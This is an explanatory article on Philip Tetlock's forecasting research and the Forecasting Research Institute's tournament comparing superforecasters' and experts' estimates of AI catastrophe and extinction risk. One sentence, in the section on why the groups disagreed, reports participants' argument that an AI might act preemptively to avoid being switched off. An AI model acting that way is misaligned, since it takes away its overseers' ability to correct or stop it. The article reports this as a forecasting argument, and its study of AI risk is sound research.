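# Philip Tetlock's forecasting research and its use on AI risk

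## What did Tetlock's studies of political forecasting find?

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who measures how well people predict political and economic events. He began collecting forecasts from professional experts in the 1980s. From 2011, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a forecasting tournament run by the research arm of the US intelligence community. He later co-founded the company Good Judgment Inc. and the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, which has asked experts and proven forecasters about the dangers of AI. The weight those AI forecasts deserve depends partly on what the political studies found about who forecasts well, how far ahead they can do it, and what helps them.

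### Scoring a forecast

Ordinary political predictions are hard to mark. As Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out, "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, and a forecaster in trouble can always plead that the event nearly happened or is still on its way. Tetlock's studies ask for a number instead, on a question with a deadline and a checkable answer. The usual mark for that number is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950:

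Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event 80% and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p.

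The Good Judgment Project used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including the event not happening, so scores run from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, this doubles the score, to 0.08 and 1.28 in the example above.

The score combines two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Resolution is the degree to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city. A forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and no resolution, and scores 0.21. Another forecaster who says 10% on half the mornings and 50% on the other half, with rain following at those rates, is equally well calibrated but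 scores 0.17, because she can tell the drier days from the wetter ones. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, show that, in general, the Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are, which no forecaster can influence.

### *Expert Political Judgment*

Tetlock's first large study ran for almost twenty years and appeared in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others whose work involved some forecasting, and they agreed only after he promised them anonymity. A typical question offered three possible futures. Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, with the expert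 rating each from 0 to 10. Tetlock and colleagues counted about 29,000 predictions in total. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives 82,361, probably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately.

The experts were overconfident. According to the same review, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a mechanical rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models outperformed everyone. Specialists struggled to forecast better in their own field than experts from other fields did, so knowing the subject helped less than one would expect.

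Accuracy also fell as forecasts reached further into the future. Most questions closed within one, three or five years, and both specialists and outsiders did worse on the later ones. The rate of decline varied with the region, the period and the kind of event. The main study had no data on whether forecasting becomes futile beyond five years, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) stress in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Tetlock returned to longer horizons much later.

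Better experts differed from worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock called the two styles "fox" and "hedgehog", labels he borrowed from Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a fragment of Greek poetry in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied a single analytical tool across many subjects, piled up arguments for a favoured conclusion, and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources, were comfortable saying "maybe", and qualified their own arguments with "however". Hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing. Foxes beat it, and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule too, though not by much. The two groups overlapped, and the finding is a correlation, so it does not establish that a hedgehog who adopted foxlike habits would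 forecast better.

The average expert narrowly beat random guessing, and the foxes beat it by more. Most people know the book for a cruder claim, that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which was Tetlock's own image for random guessing. *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"*, in Scientific American, called the book "a devastating critique" of experts. Some of the confusion comes from the score having two parts, calibration and resolution. The experts were worse calibrated than someone who gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance. They did better on resolution, but that was easy because equal chances have no resolution at all.

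The only laypeople in the study, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did worse than the experts and worse than chance. The people Tetlock called "dilettantes" kept pace with the specialists, and Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, went back to the book and found that they were experts with doctorates, working outside their precise area. Many readers had taken the word to mean amateurs.

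The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known objection to the main result. In *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he noted that every question had to pass what the book's appendix calls the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test, which excluded questions whose answers experts already agreed on. He argued that this removed the questions on which expertise shows. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007), he added that sorting the answers into three sensible ranges helped the chimp, because its random guesses could never be absurd.

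Writing with Karvetski and colleagues about longer-range questions, Tetlock argues that a fair test uses questions of middling difficulty, in a "Goldilocks zone". If the question is who will be president of the United States in 25 years, the sceptics win automatically, and if it is whether Pakistan or Iceland is likelier to acquire nuclear weapons, anybody looks skilled. In the same paper he complains that reviewers "eager to call out pseudo-expertise" often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, offers another reply by treating the more-of-the-same rule, rather than random guessing, as the proper baseline. Easy questions would have helped that rule as well as the experts, since the right answer to many of them is that nothing much changes. Caplan's narrower point still holds, because the study covers questions on which experts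 disagree and does not test the settled core of their fields.

### The ACE tournament

Tetlock later conceded that the book had another limit, because it measured how experts forecast under ordinary conditions, working alone with no public winners or losers and little reason to try hard. In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) opened a tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), that made it possible to test how well people could do with training, teammates and a scoreboard. Five university-based teams recruited volunteers and put probabilities on the same questions, which ranged from the price of Brent crude to whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. According to Schoemaker and Tetlock's article *Superforecasting* (2016), more than 25,000 forecasters had made well over a million predictions by the time the tournament ended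 in 2015.

The Good Judgment Project won the IARPA tournament. Over the first two years, its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The method beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

The project also ran experiments inside the tournament to learn what makes forecasts accurate. It started the first year with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some received no training, some a module on imagining scenarios, and some a module on probability. The probability module took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.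 The project also varied how much people interacted. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some joined teams of up to 25 who argued on a website, and some traded in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the forecast. In the second year, the project repeated the most effective arrangements.

Mellers and colleagues give the second-year scores by when people made their forecasts, on the 0–2 scale and for questions that stayed open at least a month:

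| Condition, year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Working in teams helped throughout. Training helped people who worked alone, but in the second year it added little for teams except midway through the time a question was open. The second-year results may understate the benefit of training, because some people in that year's untrained group had taken the scenario module the year before. The benefit was clearer in the first year, and it is striking that 45 minutes of instruction had any measurable effect over a forecasting season of at least eight months.

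Tetlock and colleagues roughly account for the winning margin as follows: about 10% from recruiting and keeping better forecasters, 10% from training, 10% from working in teams or markets, and 35% from the statistics used to combine the forecasts. They judged teams and markets about equally useful. But AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes other figures from the project in which markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%. Atanasov and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared two market designs with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The market with an automated scoring rule, which always offers a price to trade at, was more accurate than the one where traders had to find each other.

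The bottom row of the table shows the project's best-known forecasters, the "superforecasters". At the end of the first year, the project gave this title to the top 2% of its forecasters, five from each of the twelve experimental conditions, and put them into five teams of twelve. Some of the experts it consulted expected the move to fail. The superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average, as would be expected if their first-year success had mostly been luck. In their first season together, their averaged forecasts beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper from the project, reports that their lead held for a second year. Much of the lead came from resolution. Superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams,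 but the larger difference was that they were readier to give high probabilities to events that happened and low probabilities to events that did not.

It is harder to say how much of this is talent, because the superforecasters also had a flattering title and able teammates, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate these effects, and planned experiments to test how regular forecasters would do if they were called "late bloomers" and how superforecasters would do without their title. Other evidence points to a lasting skill. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 participants over two years and found that individual accuracy was surprisingly consistent, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge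 and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy.

Even the best forecasters still missed some events. One first-year question asked whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

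The largest single gain, the 35%, came from combining the forecasts statistically after they were made. The project's best algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to some forecasters than to others, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1, whichever was nearer. It did this because forecasters often hold different pieces of evidence. If many people each say 70% on partly separate grounds, somebody who knew everything they know would be more confident than any of them. One way to make the adjustment is to convert the probability into odds and raise the odds to a power above 1. With an illustrative power of 2, 70% becomes odds of 7 to 3, then 49 to 9, or about 84%. This improves the simple Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.02 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.49 to about 0.71 if it doesn't. The method therefore improves accuracy only if the crowd is on the correct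 side of 50% often enough, and the project had to use past results to set the strength of the push.

Tetlock is the best known of these researchers, but Mellers contributed at least as much to the experiments. The 2014 report credits both with the concept and design, and Mellers with drafting the paper. She and eleven colleagues, not including Tetlock, collected the data, built the models and ran the analyses. Ville Satopää and Jonathan Baron were lead authors on the main papers about combining forecasts. Tetlock wrote the 2005 book alone and was first author on *Forecasting Tournaments*, which argues that scored contests could help settle policy disputes.

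### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

The most widely repeated result from ACE is that superforecasters using only public sources reportedly beat intelligence analysts with classified information by about 30%. The figure comes from a Washington Post column of 1 November 2013, in which David Ignatius, citing an unnamed participant in the project, wrote that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secret material. He gave no data. A commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting for government, says that somebody leaked the result and that the intelligence community never denied it.

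Writers who want a firmer source usually cite a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues, which circulated without appearing in a journal. Ignatius cannot have relied on its full results, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when he wrote. Goldstein's team took 139 questions from the tournament's third year that had also run on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market for analysts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe this market as one of two crowd-forecasting platforms the agencies sponsored in the 2010s. The analysts' market scored 0.23, and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% better.

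That difference is real, but the winning method pooled thousands of regular forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters, so the result does not compare superforecasters with analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment Inc. acknowledge this in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, and add that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Even members of the project had blurred this distinction. A 2017 paper by Mellers and others cited Goldstein's study for the claim that superforecasters outperformed analysts by roughly 30%.

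Leech and Yagudin's main criticism is that the project's forecasts went through the weighting and pushing described above, while the analysts' forecasts came from a market that seems to have had little trading. When Goldstein's team compared the two groups' market forecasts, the project's volunteers and the analysts did about equally well. A plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Leech and Yagudin conclude that the algorithm accounts for part of the 34.7%, and suspect that it would have narrowed the gap if applied to the analysts' forecasts, but nobody has tested this. Goldstein's team also chose the project's best-performing method after seeing the results, though several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

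Good Judgment Inc. responds indirectly by citing the project's fourth year, when a market for superforecasters alone was about as accurate as the pooled method that had beaten the analysts the year before. This makes it plausible that a superforecaster market would also have beaten the analysts' market, but the inference combines two comparisons from different years on different questions.

It is also unclear how well the internal market represents what analysts know, because they chose which questions to answer. A specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing about the rouble. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tried to compare the market with 99 forecasts from 41 of analysts' usual written reports. They had experienced analysts turn the reports' wording into probabilities, and found the market more accurate. Mandel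 (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that those analysts had first given their own views on the same questions. Across five analysts, the accuracy of the probabilities they drew from the reports had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of their own forecasts, so the test may have measured the analysts' own judgment more than the reports' accuracy.

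ACE therefore left open whether skilled generalists forecast better than people who know the subject, a question the 30% claim had seemed to settle. When Leech and Yagudin searched the literature in 2022, they found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts on equal terms. In that study, the forecasters were ahead by about 3%.

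## Why did Tetlock turn to long-run risks, and what does he do at the organisations he co-founded?

ACE ended in 2015, and Tetlock and Mellers founded Good Judgment Inc. (GJI) the same year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are You a Super Forecaster?*. Penn Today (2015) described GJI as a commercial spin-off of the Good Judgment Project, with the project's former manager, Terry Murray, as chief executive. GJI sells superforecasters' forecasts to public bodies and companies, either by subscription or on questions a client commissions. It also sells training and runs tournaments inside clients' organisations. Village.do, a business directory, lists Warren Hatch as chief executive and Tetlock, Mellers and Murray as co-founders and advisers.

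Tetlock has a larger part in the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that launched publicly in 2022. He is its president and chief scientist, Josh Rosenberg is chief executive, and the economist Ezra Karger directs research. The core team announced at the launch also included Michael Page, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. They wanted to work on questions that earlier tournaments had avoided, such as very unlikely events and outcomes too distant to check, and to make forecasts more useful to policymakers. Tetlock's papers on long-run forecasting from this period list Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and the John Templeton Foundation as the main philanthropic funders. Open Philanthropy also pays for much of the research on AI risk.

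### Forecasts that nobody can score

Tetlock was interested in catastrophe before he co-founded either organisation. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, recorded in 2019 at the effective altruism conference EA Global, he traced his research back to 1984, when American liberals feared that Ronald Reagan would bring on a nuclear war and conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but both easily explained them afterwards. Tetlock started recording experts' forecasts so that the experts could not rewrite them later.

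That remedy works only when the outcomes are known. The longest ACE forecasts were for about two years ahead, and most were for a year or less. A forecast about human extinction by 2100 would be scored too late for the result to reward careful work or guide policy, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score it. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 1% would get a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said 10% would get 0.01, but both thought survival likely, and one outcome cannot show whose estimate was nearer the true risk.

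*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022) proposed a new kind of tournament to get around this. The tournament would still score forecasts against real events, as the "gold standard", and would add a "silver standard", which tests how well skilled forecasters predict one another's judgments.

### Reciprocal scoring

The silver standard is based on a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, October 2021), which Tetlock and Mellers co-wrote. The organiser splits forecasters with good records into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close she comes to the other team's median. Suppose the five members of one team put the chance of some catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%, so their median is 3%. A forecaster on the other team who answered 10% has a squared error of 0.0049 (0.07²) and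 earns less than a teammate who answered 4%, whose squared error is 0.0001 (0.01²). The organiser can pay both of them that week instead of waiting until 2100.

The method relies on each team expecting the other to work hard and answer honestly. If they do, a forecaster's best guess at the other team's answer is her own best estimate of the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate the risk of laziness with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who gives a different number loses the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, the other two can win only by doing it as well. The argument also assumes that people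 who do the work will reach the same answer, which is a strong assumption on a subject as disputed as AI risk.

Forecasters might also leave out something they know because they doubt that the other team has found it. Karger and colleagues reply that leaving it out is unlikely to help when teams are large. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anyone who finds it must still persuade their teammates.

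Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 online volunteers, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the price of oil, Covid cases in New York and the temperature in Sydney. One group was offered prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the first two groups scored almost the same, at −0.53 and −0.52, and the lottery group did worse, at −0.34. On a second measure, which used the full range of each person's estimates, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

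This is good evidence that the method motivates people to make an effort. It is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because the questions closed in under four weeks and the superforecasters on the panel were competing on accuracy. In a tournament about the year 2100, it will be decades before either team's forecasts can be scored against real events.

A second study put the method to its intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many fewer would die if the government immediately imposed each of 13 policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020. Nobody can check that estimate, but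 the forecasts of total deaths can be compared with the recorded numbers. The forecasters' pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States recorded just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had recorded more than 300,000 deaths that year by the end of September.

The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that two teams can agree and both be wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement "may reflect shared misconceptions", and consider the danger greatest for questions about what a policy would have done, which no outcome can settle. They propose to trust the silver standard only where it performs well against real events or makes estimates less erratic. They would also give the teams forecasts and explanations that had already done well on questions with known answers. These measures should catch errors that show up early,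 but they cannot catch a mistaken belief that doesn't affect events over the next few years.

### Short-run questions and useful explanations

Much therefore depends on finding short-run questions that bear on the long-run one. Tetlock had been working on this for several years. At EA Global he showed a cluster of questions that experts had suggested in 2015 for spotting early signs that AI would displace large numbers of white-collar workers by 2040 or 2050. One was whether DeepMind's AlphaGo program would beat the world Go champion in 2016, and another whether half of American accounting jobs would be automated by 2020.

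Experts gave each sign in a similar cluster on robotic warfare a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if the world is heading for that future, divided by the probability if it is not. They gave a ratio of 2.5 to the humanoid robot Atlas completing an army navigation course by 2020. If Atlas did so, someone who had put the chance of widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025 at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to odds of 2.5 to 9, or about 22%. The ratios were the experts' opinions, and Tetlock told the audience that he would not vouch for them.

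The 2022 paper with Karger and Atanasov turns loose clusters into "conditional trees", in which forecasters estimate the long-run risk twice for each short-run event, once supposing that it happens and once supposing that it does not. A good question moves the estimates apart and brings forecasters closer to agreement within each branch. The paper measures this with an evidence ratio:

Evidence ratio = |mean P(X|A) − mean P(X|not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation within the branches)

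Here X is the catastrophe, A is the short-run event, and ε is a constant added to the spread. If forecasters give X an average probability of 15% when A happens and 5% when it does not, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each case, the ratio is about 2. If A is the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, the two averages should be the same and the ratio close to zero. The ratio measures how relevant forecasters think A is to X. If their theory of the risk is wrong, a question can have a high ratio and still be a poor guide to whether X will happen.

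The third remedy is to give forecasters credit when others read their written reasons, revise their estimates and get better Brier scores as a result. If a reader moves from 40% to 60% and the event happens, his score improves from 0.36 to 0.16 and the writer gains 0.20. If the event does not happen, the writer loses 0.20. This works only on questions that resolve, so even a very good argument about 2100 earns nothing unless it also improves forecasts for the next few years. FRI's first large trial of these ideas was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, which brought together more than 200 experts and skilled forecasters.

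### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Some evidence on long-range forecasting came from questions Tetlock had asked decades earlier. In 1988 and 1997, alongside the main research for *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked small groups which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts in the paper on slow-moving variables in world politics.

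Specialists on nuclear weapons predicted more accurately than other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057, and at 10 and 25 years they easily beat a rule that always predicted no change. Border specialists had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the rest, a difference that chance could explain. As the horizon lengthened, forecasts of borders also got worse about two and a half times as fast as forecasts of nuclear weapons.

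Only 13 people answered in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and only 34 answered in 1997. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries whose nuclear status changed, so the specialists' lead rests on three countries. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts against hypothetical outcomes, that lead grew if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the data are poor evidence of how well people judge small risks. Tetlock and colleagues say the study's main value is to prompt better studies.

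Even so, the study qualifies Tetlock's earlier scepticism, which rested on forecasts of up to five years. It suggests that specialists can forecast better than non-specialists over decades when a process is slow and has recognisable warning signs. Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear proliferation because it seemed to be such a process, but it is much less clear that AI is one.

The study also describes how people can miscalculate risk over a century. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in 100 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding the yearly risks instead gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%.

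### What Tetlock has said about existential risk and AI

At EA Global in 2019, Tetlock said that poor accuracy in the short term might imply that long-range planning "does not make sense", though he made an exception for forecasts with a strong scientific basis, such as climate forecasts. Looking back at the AI questions from 2015, he said the future was coming "more slowly than some people might have thought". He thought subject experts were better at suggesting questions than at answering them. When the interviewer asked whether superforecasters should guide decisions about the risk of war, he said their work was not ready for that.

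The same year, in his second interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours (*Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*), Tetlock argued that leaders who consulted well-run forecasting tournaments would be less likely to blunder into disaster. He expected them to see the need for safeguards against accidental war and for limits on cyber, biological and nuclear competition.

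By 2022 Tetlock was co-writing papers that defended attempts to forecast catastrophes. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb had dismissed superforecasting as a "masquerade" that was useless for rare disasters. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that ACE's organisers had deliberately chosen events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They conceded that the benefit of their methods should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and said that nobody knew how quickly. But they argued that Taleb needed probabilities too, because governments cannot afford to prepare for every conceivable disaster and so have to judge which are likelier. Tetlock and Taleb had tried to write a joint paper in 2013 but never finished it, partly because of this disagreement.

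Tetlock's paper with Karger and Atanasov is more hopeful. The three expected forecasters who revise their estimates quickly as news arrives to be more useful in such tournaments than visionaries who see decades ahead. They thought the work worth doing even if it improved forecasts only modestly, and only for events one to five years ahead. They also opposed inflating small risks to get policymakers' attention, because forecasters who did so would lose credibility.

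In his latest remarks, at a June 2026 conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock returned to the theme he started with in 1984. He said people often have "very limited predictive ability" and great confidence in the explanations they construct afterwards. He added that prominent experts have little reason to give numbers, since the best they can do is tie.

Tetlock does not appear to have published his own probability of an AI catastrophe. The 2022 paper contains such figures, including a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 on one branch of a conditional tree, but only to show how a tree works. The estimates FRI has published since then come from the people it surveys.

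## How far apart were experts and superforecasters on AI risk, and did debate change their minds?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to 31 October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FRI's results cover 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, swaps those two numbers, but she also counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more superforecasters than experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and 15 studied existential risk in general.

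### How the tournament worked

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger explained the four stages. First, everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. Then superforecasters and experts joined separate teams, with each expert team drawing on all the fields, and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons throughout, producing more than five million words.

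A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Everyone forecast the main risks for dates up to 2100 and also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

FRI set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on the shorter-run questions. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which paid people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. It asked separately for each person's own belief, and its headline figures are mostly these unpaid answers. Hadshar's description of the long-run forecasts as incentivised is therefore accurate only for the predictions of other people's answers.

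### The forecasts

These are the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. The rows for AI use only the AI experts, about 30 of whom answered.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
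| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio was similar for extinction from nuclear war, which nuclear experts put at 0.5% and superforecasters at 0.07%. But both groups put extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, which counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every small risk. They may have agreed more on asteroids than on advanced AI because only asteroids have a long record to base forecasts on.

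Superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk but still thought it deserved attention. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

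These forecasts changed only a little over four months of debate. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he put little weight on the change. The change was statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and the participants had spent months talking to one another and reading the same news.

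The change is harder to interpret because 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Karger called this a big problem for measuring persuasion but not for measuring the overall levels, since he thought those who left would have changed their minds little anyway.

### Why the groups disagreed

The experts expected powerful AI only a little sooner than the superforecasters did, so timing may not explain much of their disagreement about risk. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The groups differed more on how such systems would affect the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

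FRI tested this more directly in a survey after the tournament. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Under this shared assumption, the ratio between the groups' medians fell from about nine to six, but the gap in percentage points widened. Most of the disagreement must therefore concern what happens after such AI exists. When FRI moved the deadline to 2200, the medians were much closer in proportion, at 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts.

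In the team discussions that Hadshar summarises, people who gave low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would fight back. They also argued that an AI would gain little from hunting down the last survivors. Those who gave high estimates listed ways it might happen, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might act first to avoid being switched off and might need to succeed only once. Karger watched some of these exchanges stall over what counts as evidence. An expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over about a century, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion.

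Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't be embarrassed by the outcome. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people would be. These findings fit their explanation but don't rule out others. Somebody who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The same explanation could also apply to complacent sceptics, who are just as safe from embarrassment.

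Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure (only five people), the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, whom many of them knew.

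The most common criticism concerns who the experts were. FRI recruited them by writing to organisations, university departments and company laboratories and by advertising on blogs and Twitter, then chose from several hundred applicants. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is widespread in that movement. Experts willing to spend months on an unpublished forecasting exercise may also be unusually open to strange ideas. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although FRI says the sample included well-published researchers from leading laboratories.

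Karger accepts that this was a "convenience sample" that represents no larger group, and that many of the experts were younger than people might expect, but he notes that their estimates resemble those in earlier surveys of experts. He also thinks selection could have narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. The most alarmed researchers may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters told him they had declined because they thought the experts were plainly wrong. If many others stayed away for that reason, superforecasters as a whole are even less worried than those who took part.

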